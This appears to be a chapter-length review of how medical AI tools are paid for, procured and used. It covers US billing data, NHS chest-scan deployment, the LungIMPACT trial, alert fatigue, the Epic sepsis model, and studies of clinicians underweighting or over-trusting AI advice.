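Wu and colleagues were the first to use these codes to study medical AI. They searched 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023 and found 16 AI procedures that a doctor could bill for. Four of them had more than 1,000 claims.

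| What the software does | Claims to June 2023 | Example of price |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan | 67,306 | $930 (Medicare) |
| Detects diabetic retinopathy | 15,097 | $45 (Medicare) |
| Measures plaque in the heart's arteries | 4,459 | $372 (private insurer) |
| Measures liver tissue on a scan | 2,428 | $693 (private insurer) |
| Twelve other procedures together | 2,220 | varies |

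Two of the procedures had no claims, and three had one each. Their median age was about a year, so the low totals partly reflect how recently anyone could bill for them. The heart software had the highest price in the table, but it had also been billable the longest, since its code took effect in 2018 and the others in 2021 or later.

Payment can limit the use of a tool that works, as the eye test shows. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid about $45 per test in 2021. In a made-up example, a clinic pays the supplier $25 per test and spends $10 on staff time. It keeps about $10, so it needs nearly 1,000 tests to recover the price of a $10,000 camera. A large diabetes clinic could do that many in a year, but a family doctor might need a decade. Some researchers cited by Wu and colleagues think it may be common for a clinic's costs to exceed $45 per test, in which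 case it loses money on each one.

Medicare calculates a service's price from separate scores for the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance. The eye software scores zero for the doctor's work because no doctor reads the image. Its score for running costs is 1.34, compared with 0.53 for the equivalent service without AI. Payment has shifted from the doctor's work to the software, and a doctor whose income depends on reading images has little reason to want that change.

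*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports use as a share of an insured population, which the earlier study did not. Among 15,994,063 adults with commercial insurance, 8,272 received a service that used AI software between 2018 and 2023, or about one in 1,900. The number of services grew about twentyfold, from 335 a year to 6,939, but the heart software accounted for three-quarters of the total.

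About 89% of the patients with AI claims lived in metropolitan areas. Health maintenance organisations, plans that keep patients to a narrow network and often require a family doctor's referral, accounted for only 12%, while the more flexible preferred provider plans accounted for 44%. Without figures for how many people had each type of plan, it is impossible to tell from these shares whether one type pays for AI more readily. But they fit with Wu and colleagues' finding that 32% of the postal districts with AI claims were high-income, compared with 17% for other claims.

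Both studies understate how much AI American hospitals use. Neither covers software that a hospital buys out of its own budget, and Wu and colleagues had to leave out newer mammography tools because they share a billing code with the old ones. Both also stop in 2023. They are good measures of how rarely clinics receive a payment for each use of an AI tool.

### Installing chest-scan tools in England

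If payment were the main obstacle, providing the money up front should bring quick results. In July 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) set aside £21 million for AI tools that read chest X-rays and CT scans, mostly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. These trusts formed 12 regional networks to buy the tools together.

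Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the programme through 51 interviews and 57 meetings and other events. The networks were supposed to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. Of the three networks the researchers studied most closely, one signed in March 2024, another in May and the last in September. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using their tools. By June 2025, 19 months after the contracts were due, 43 were using them.

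The delays began with choosing a product. Each network assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers (the staff who take the images and sometimes report on them), computer specialists and others, many of whom were already busy with winter patients. Each panel received four to nine bids. Some members felt they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and the suppliers sent so much technical paperwork that important details were easy to miss. The bids also took little account of each hospital's computer systems.

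Sixteen suppliers had bid, and the networks in the study chose only two of them. Every network then received queries from losing suppliers, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. After choosing a supplier, networks often found that they had no authority to sign for their member trusts. Some networks had one trust sign and the others adopt its contract, while elsewhere each trust went through the process itself. This added several more weeks.

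Engineers had to repeat much of the installation work at each hospital. The tool had to exchange images and results with two systems in each radiology department, one that stores the scans and another that manages the list of patients, and neighbouring trusts often had different versions of both. One network had already given all its trusts the same systems, so engineers could connect the tool once. Another decided to standardise its systems as part of the programme, which may help with future tools but delayed this one.

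Each trust also had its own patient safety and data protection committees, with their own forms. Many trusts would not or could not accept a form completed by another trust, and some committees met so rarely that finished applications had to wait. At one hospital, a safety officer sped up approval by joining a project meeting to go through the documents. Trusts with a dedicated project manager moved faster than those where clinical staff had to collect signatures between seeing patients.

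Suppliers usually trained a few staff, who then taught their colleagues. One trust found that its computers could not restrict the tool to people who had completed the training, so it kept a written log instead. That was workable in a radiology department, but would be much harder in an emergency department with a large and changing staff. Senior doctors also asked who would be accountable if disease was missed on a scan with an AI reading, but got no answer from the training.

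Most of this delay happened before doctors could see any of the machine's advice, so little of it came from doctors rejecting that advice. Ramsay and colleagues point out that the same obstacles have slowed other new technology in hospitals. The programme was the first of its size, and later purchases may go faster now that templates and contracts exist. But the trusts in it had money, national support and a choice of approved suppliers, so a hospital acting alone could well take longer.

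It is harder to establish whether the money was well spent. Trusts had to supply figures on how they performed before the tools arrived, for comparison with later results. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, found that only 8 of 11 networks had submitted any, partly because the figures were in separate databases that many trusts could not link.

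### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

Eight of the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied chose tools that could move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, whether or not a clinician agreed with the software. Readers in these hospitals were supposed to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's findings, but the software had already set the order in which they assessed patients.

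The LungIMPACT trial tested whether such reordering helps patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. A commercial tool, qXR, read every X-ray, and the person writing the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, the software also moved abnormal X-rays up the list. The trial therefore separated the effect of reordering from the effect of having AI at all.

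The software shortened the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34, but nothing after the report changed by more than chance could explain.

| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritising | With prioritising |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan (any reason) | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
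| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

The cancers' stage at diagnosis was also similar. The trial was large enough to detect a ten-day improvement in time to diagnosis, and its results make an improvement that large unlikely, although prioritisation could still have saved a few days.

Most of the result is explained by how little time the software saved, which was 13 hours of a 46-day wait, or about 1%. Even if every later step had moved up by the same 13 hours, hardly any patient would have noticed. But the patients then joined other queues. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day, but only 477 patients were scanned within 72 hours and only 172 on the same day, split almost evenly between the two groups. Woznitza said in a statement from University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026), "The bottleneck isn't the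 reporting; it's everything that happens next." He listed telling the patient, booking the scan, finding a clinic slot and holding the specialists' meeting.

Members of the same team had earlier shortened the wait without AI by having radiographers report each X-ray while the patient was still in the department and send anyone with a suspicious result straight for a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study included only 49 cancers, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger, but the change eliminated the wait for a report, whereas prioritising only changes the order in which X-rays are read. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not pay for prioritising in this setting unless an AI flag also triggers the later steps. The chest pain program in the emergency department that was short of cardiac beds failed for much the same reason.

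The trial also provides rare data on how clinicians review AI in live use. Of the 558 patients who proved to have lung cancer, the software had marked the X-rays of 503 as abnormal. Clinicians reported 53 of those as normal, a false-override rate of 11%. The software had passed the other 55 as normal, and clinicians found something abnormal in 22 of them, a catch rate of 40%. Among these patients, then, clinicians added more misses than they corrected, raising the total from 55 to 86.

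These rates leave out the patients without cancer, for whom the reviewers did useful work. The software and the reports disagreed on 30% of all the X-rays. When experts re-examined most of those, they confirmed 1,306 of the software's flags for nodules (small spots on the lung) and rejected 5,783. Sending everyone with a flag for a CT scan would have made the scanning queue far longer. Some of the 53 overrides may have been reasonable at the time, because the abnormality the software marked may not have been the cancer. The investigators know of only a few definite mistakes by the people writing the reports. But those 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the software and the report both found something wrong. The investigators plan to study these cases further.

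### The tools that doctors adopted by themselves

While hospitals were negotiating contracts for cleared devices, doctors began using general chatbots and AI assistants that search the medical literature. These products have not gone through device clearance. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 American physicians in January and February. More than 80% said they used AI in their work, twice the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

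*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on another survey, which found that use had surged over the year. Many physicians were using AI to review the literature and make clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy. In October, Newsroom America (2026) relayed a Harvard Gazette report on a study that counted 556,200 doctors using AI, many of them for questions outside their expertise. The company OpenEvidence (2026) says in its own press release that researchers at Stanford and Harvard found physicians choosing its medical assistant more often than all other chatbots combined.

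The AMA survey and the insurance claims measure different things. A doctor who used a chatbot once a month to tidy up a letter could count as a user in the survey, while each insurance claim represents a test on a patient. Much of the use in the survey was for paperwork and summaries, where a mistake is less dangerous than on a scan and a doctor has less need of a clinical trial. Researchers have also tested chatbots on large numbers of exam questions and past cases, which is the cheapest kind of validation.

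Even so, their spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors are waiting for proof. Doctors' stated requirements are a poor guide to what they will use. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said that validation of safety and effectiveness was important for adopting AI, but many of the same people were already using products that had not met that standard. Similarly, the physicians in the MYCIN team's survey put explanations first, but electrocardiographs that explained little came into wide use.

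Convenience explains more, because a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone within seconds, without a purchasing panel, a safety committee or a billing code. The hospital doesn't have to connect anything, so none of the stages that delayed the English trusts apply. Unlike an alert, a chatbot appears only when the doctor wants it, and it can help with treatment, which doctors look up more often than diagnosis. Overconfidence probably kept doctors from consulting the early diagnostic programs. It matters less if many of the questions fall outside the doctor's own field, as when a heart specialist asks about a skin drug, because the doctor is then less likely to feel sure of the answer already.

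Doctors may also feel that they are validating a chatbot when they try it on questions they can answer. This only works for tools that are often wrong. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error, a doctor who carefully checks 30 answers has a better than even chance of finding none. The doctor would then have good reason to like the product but almost no information about how often it could harm a patient.

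Validation seems to serve mainly as a requirement for tools that hospitals have to buy, and does much less to make clinicians want to use them. As a result, the most popular tools are among the hardest to supervise. A hospital that installs a chest X-ray tool can compare the tool's findings with the final reports, as the LungIMPACT team did, and calculate how often the reviewers were right to disagree with it. But when a doctor consults a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital usually has no record of the exchange, so it cannot tell whether the doctor corrected a mistake or copied one into the patient's notes.

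## How clinicians come to reject correct advice

Tools installed by hospitals often interrupt clinicians with warnings they did not ask for, unlike chatbots, which doctors choose to consult. After enough useless warnings, clinicians learn to dismiss them unread. Even experts who read a machine's advice carefully can give it too little weight.

### An overdose that the software flagged

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. He was due a dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). The doctor meant to order one 160 mg pill, but an input error turned the order into 38.5 pills.

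In a case reported in The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), a doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed a correct overdose alert from the ordering software. A nurse then followed the mistaken order and gave the pills to a boy, who swallowed them all. She later told Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who wrote a book about such failures, that she had thought what a good kid he was to take so many. Hours after taking the pills, the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

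In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter explains why this was not simple carelessness. UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month, and its pharmacists 160,000. If each alert took one minute to check, the pharmacists' share, more than 5,000 a day, would fill the working day of 11 people. The software also had no way to mark serious errors differently from trivial ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). An alert about a 38-fold overdose therefore looked much like the alerts the pharmacist had rightly dismissed all day.

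### Why dismissal becomes a habit

Other hospital equipment adds to the number of alerts. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a hospital where intensive care monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. In a study of primary care clinics for US veterans, clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day.

The habit of dismissing alerts is easy to understand when few of them are correct. Suppose that the positive predictive value is 4%, so 96 alerts in 100 are false. A nurse who carefully investigates 20 alerts in a row has a 44% chance of finding that all of them are false. Dismissing an alert unread takes a second and is usually right. The nurse notices the time lost to a false alert immediately, but may never learn that a dismissed alert was correct, because the harm can come days later or on another ward.

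Some evidence links receiving more alerts to overriding a larger share of them. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that were unsafe or needed a lower dose because of a patient's weak kidneys. Over three years, prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% on average. Alert fatigue could explain this difference, but frequent overriding could also increase the number of alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the drug may see the same alert at the next renewal.

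### How many overrides are mistakes

Doctors override computerized alerts at very high rates. At one Saudi hospital in 2020, they overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). A review of 23 studies found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*).

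In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked a sample of overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines to judge whether they were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from none to all, depending on the study and the kind of alert. Five of the studies also looked for harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

These figures also set a lower limit on the false-override rate, if an appropriate override means that the alert was wrong for that patient. In a study of outpatient clinics by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors overrode 78 of every 100 kidney alerts. Reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate, so about 69 of the 78 were mistakes. If all 22 accepted alerts were correct, doctors rejected 69 of 91 correct alerts, or 76%. If some accepted alerts were wrong, the rate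 is higher. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other alerts in the study.

| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Correct alerts overridden, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 7% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 22% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 70% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 76% |

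Doctors came close to blanket rejection of allergy and kidney alerts. They overrode both at almost the same rate, although most of the overridden allergy alerts were wrong and most of the overridden kidney alerts were right. They did better with alerts about duplicate drugs, accepting most of them and usually being right to override the rest.

However, judgements about which overrides are appropriate are unreliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts from the same three years, in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, and the override rate was again 60%. But its reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji and colleagues' study. By this more lenient standard, doctors rejected at least 32% of correct interaction alerts, rather than at least 57%. The more lenient reviewers also examined the 62 prescribers with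 the highest override rates, whose overrides might be expected to be worse than average. The overrides they judged inappropriate still exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

The reasons doctors enter for overrides may explain part of the disagreement. At the Saudi hospital, doctors chose the most common reason, "will monitor as recommended", for a third of overrides. A reviewer who accepts that reason without further evidence will call the override appropriate, while one who expects proof of a later blood test may not.

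Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by the harm they could prevent and switching off the ones that rarely matter. Ranking helps only if clinicians heed the highest-ranked alerts, and clinicians in Kenya have rejected even red alerts from an AI assistant.

### The Epic sepsis model

Most drug alerts apply fixed rules, but alerts from statistical models can overwhelm staff in the same way. Epic's sepsis model gives each hospital patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 patients, it would flag about 180, of whom about 23 would develop sepsis, and miss another 47 who would.

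*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in emergency departments, cites a positive predictive value of 12% for hospitalised patients. The model's alerts could also be redundant, because it used antibiotic orders to calculate the risk, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect sepsis.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

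Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The threshold was set in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same sensitivity. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

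Those percentages count each patient once, however many alerts the patient sets off. But a nurse deals with alerts one at a time and needs to know whether this patient is about to become septic. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week can exceed the threshold many times. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar rate in another test of the new version, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

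Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by silencing repeats, for instance for eight hours after each alert. They can also raise the alert threshold, but the model will then miss more patients. Without such measures, a nurse who ignores most sepsis alerts is rejecting some correct advice, but investigating every alert would take time from patients known to be ill. The hospital that chose the threshold bears much of the responsibility for this dilemma.

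### Experts who read the advice and underweight it

Automation neglect, giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, can occur even when clinicians are not overwhelmed by alerts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients. The AI, CheXpert, had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality. Radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

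The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better to copy its answers. When they could see its probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

These radiologists were not hostile to the technology. Before starting, they had read about the AI's accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered it inaccurate.

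To find out how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, the researchers had 68 of them read the same X-rays with and without it. Some did so in sessions at least two weeks apart, so they would forget their earlier answers, and the others always did the unaided reading first.

The researchers then compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, as the Leeds abdominal pain program did. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication of odds into addition, which allows a separate weight for each source:

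log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which that evidence should multiply the odds. For someone who combines the two sources perfectly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*.

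The researchers took the radiologists' own log-odds from their unaided answers. They estimated the strength of the AI's evidence from how often the abnormality was present when the AI gave a particular probability, then looked for the weights that best reproduced the radiologists' answers with the AI. Because a radiologist can read the same image differently on another day, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of that image to correct for the inconsistency. The best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*.

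Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 4. The odds should then be even, a 50% chance, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would put the chance at about 30%.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports automation neglect both in a new experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations and in a reanalysis of the radiologists' answers.

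### Treating the AI as an independent second opinion

Underweighting alone cannot explain why assistance made some answers worse. A radiologist who adjusts an answer in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer than one who doesn't adjust it. Yet in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, assistance improved answers when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality and made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also made answers worse when the radiologist had been correctly confident before seeing the AI's prediction.

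The researchers concluded that the radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and raises the estimate to 60%. But the AI based its 30% on the same shadow. If it normally gives a much higher figure when such a shadow proves to be disease, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate.

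For 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI as independent moved the radiologists' assessments in the wrong direction, and on these they did worse with the AI than without it. They did better with the AI on the quarter of readings where the same mistake moved their assessments in the right direction and not too far. A statistical model that included both this mistake and the underweighting could reproduce this pattern, but models that included only the underweighting could not.

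The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there, and it helped them most in those cases. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of being sued made radiologists unwilling to lower an estimate once they had suspected disease.

The experiment is limited because the specialists' pooled opinion is not proof of disease, no patient's care depended on the answers, and CheXpert dates from 2019. Also, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI. Still, the harm was concentrated in cases where the AI's predictions were uncertain, so the results support showing its advice selectively.

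### Physicians and language models

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. The cases came from the 105 that Berner and colleagues used to test QMR and its rivals in 1994. They had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

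The physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next tests they would order. Graders scored the answers without knowing who wrote them. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This looks like automation neglect, but the trial can't rule out the simpler explanation that some physicians never got the good answer they appear to have rejected. An X-ray program gives every radiologist the same probability, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while 9 of the 25 physicians with access to it had used it at most once before. The figure for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through six cases.

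Later models have done better still on their own. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared a more advanced model with hundreds of physicians. EMJ's *Advanced AI Language Model Outperforms Physicians in Reasoning Tasks* summarises the results. In published case conferences, the model included the correct final diagnosis in up to 78% of cases. In real emergency department cases, it identified the correct diagnosis or one close to it in up to 81.6% at admission, and beat the attending physicians at several stages. Its lead was greatest at triage, when staff have the least information about a patient.

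These results show that a model can outperform physicians on written information, but they don't establish that physicians will do better with the model. In the eardrum and gullet studies, doctors were more accurate with the tool than without it, but still less accurate than the tool alone. If the advice becomes more accurate and physicians keep giving it the same small weight, the loss to their patients will grow.

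### Private knowledge or mere discounting

Clinicians may have good reason to reject the software's advice. They talk to patients and examine them, and much of what they learn never reaches the software. They often override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, and reviewers have judged between 63% and 100% of allergy overrides appropriate. In the LungIMPACT trial, experts who re-examined disagreements over lung nodules rejected far more of the software's flags than they confirmed. A tool's accuracy can also vary so much between hospitals that a clinician without local figures is right to be cautious. The new Epic model's share of correct flags was twice as high in one health system as in another.

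Agarwal and colleagues' results support part of this defence. When the AI gave X-rays similar probabilities, the radiologists' own estimates were higher when the abnormality was present, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Perfectly combining their estimates with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%.

But having extra information is a reason to give weight to one's own reading as well, not to ignore what the AI adds. In the version of the model that makes the fullest allowance for overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's, the radiologists still gave the AI's new information about half the weight they gave their own reading. (This version fitted the answers less well than the one with both mistakes.)

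The experiment also tested the defence more directly, by withholding the clinical history from the radiologists in some rounds. If they were discounting the AI because they had facts about the patient that it lacked, their answers should have moved closer to the AI's in those rounds. The distance between their answers and the AI's did not change significantly. Radiologists may still have relied on image details they thought the AI had missed, but the patient's history does not seem to explain the discounting.

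Another possibility is that the radiologists reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI's accuracy or their own. Agarwal and colleagues leave this open, and cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. If mistaken beliefs are the cause, telling clinicians how often they and the tool have each been right could help. It would help clinicians less if they know the figures and still stick with their first impression.

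Records of routine use are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. As they gained experience, they disagreed with the AI much less often, but then kept disagreeing at a steady rate for years. The study interprets the remaining disagreement as a sign that professional judgement still matters. That may be right, but radiologists who dismissed a steady share of the AI's findings out of habit would produce the same pattern.

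To separate the two, researchers need to know whether the advice was correct in the accepted cases as well as the overridden ones. Most studies of drug alerts review only the overrides, so researchers cannot calculate how many wrong alerts the doctors accepted. For a lung clot, reviewers who have seen neither the AI's output nor the first radiologist's report could judge the case from later scans and the patient's progress. If clinicians override the AI because of private knowledge, the catch rate should be well above the false-override rate, and the gap should narrow when researchers withhold the extra facts from them. Adding those facts to the tool should also eliminate many of the disagreements.

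A hospital can do a simpler version of this with the reasons doctors already give. If a doctor overrides a kidney alert, saying the patient has taken the drug safely for years, a pharmacist can look for the earlier prescriptions and blood tests. If the reason is "will monitor", the pharmacist can check a month later whether anyone ordered the test.

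## How clinicians come to accept wrong advice

Checking the reasons doctors give for overriding the software won't reveal when they accept wrong advice, because a doctor who agrees with the software doesn't have to give a reason. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on wrong advice, for instance by calling back a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow on her mammogram. In an error of omission, a clinician misses something, such as a tumour, because the software didn't mark it.

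### Wrong flags and missing flags

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, while a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the results for those 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Wrong overall |
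|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 29% |

The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, so someone who copied every one would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only slightly. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, it is unclear how many of these mistakes they would have made without one.

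In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

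Experience protected readers less when the software missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same 60 cases with a commercial AI tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The typical reader found about 10 of those 14 alone, but only 5 or 6 with the tool. Having seen the cases before should have helped readers in the second round, so it can't explain the drop.

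The same readers became better at dismissing the tool's false alarms. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. The tool put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Only two readers then marked anything, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

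### Four routes to a wrong agreement

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who sees a suggested category before studying the mammogram may only consider whether that category is wrong, instead of working out the right one. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. He also warns that automation bias is "invisible from the inside", unlike tiredness, which a doctor can feel.

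Clinicians also come to accept wrong advice by saving effort. If checking an AI's reading properly takes as long as reading the scan unaided, the tool can save time only when the doctor checks less thoroughly. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on an eye-tracking study in which radiologists using AI spent more time looking at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the flags are right, but it leaves less attention for anything the AI missed.

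Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. On the cancers the tool had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. This drop was small compared with the fall in cancers found. Readers may also have looked straight at some of the tumours and judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them.

People may also feel less responsible for catching an error when they can count on other people or machines to check for it. The nurse in the San Francisco overdose received an order that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. In an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a doctor checks less because they feel less responsible or because they are saving effort.

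Finally, some advice is hard to check. An intensive care doctor can compare a recommended dose with the usual range in seconds, but confirming that a scan contains no other tumour requires reading all of it.

Agreeing with an AI doesn't always mean deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Two reasons were about equally common: the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and they trusted it more than themselves. When their confidence changed but their rating didn't, the usual reason was trust in the AI.

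### Training and explanations

Teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

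Physicians offered ChatGPT recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the planted errors lowered scores on the three affected cases by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

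The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to faulty advice. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. A later trial on the same question, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests cues meant to prompt closer scrutiny.

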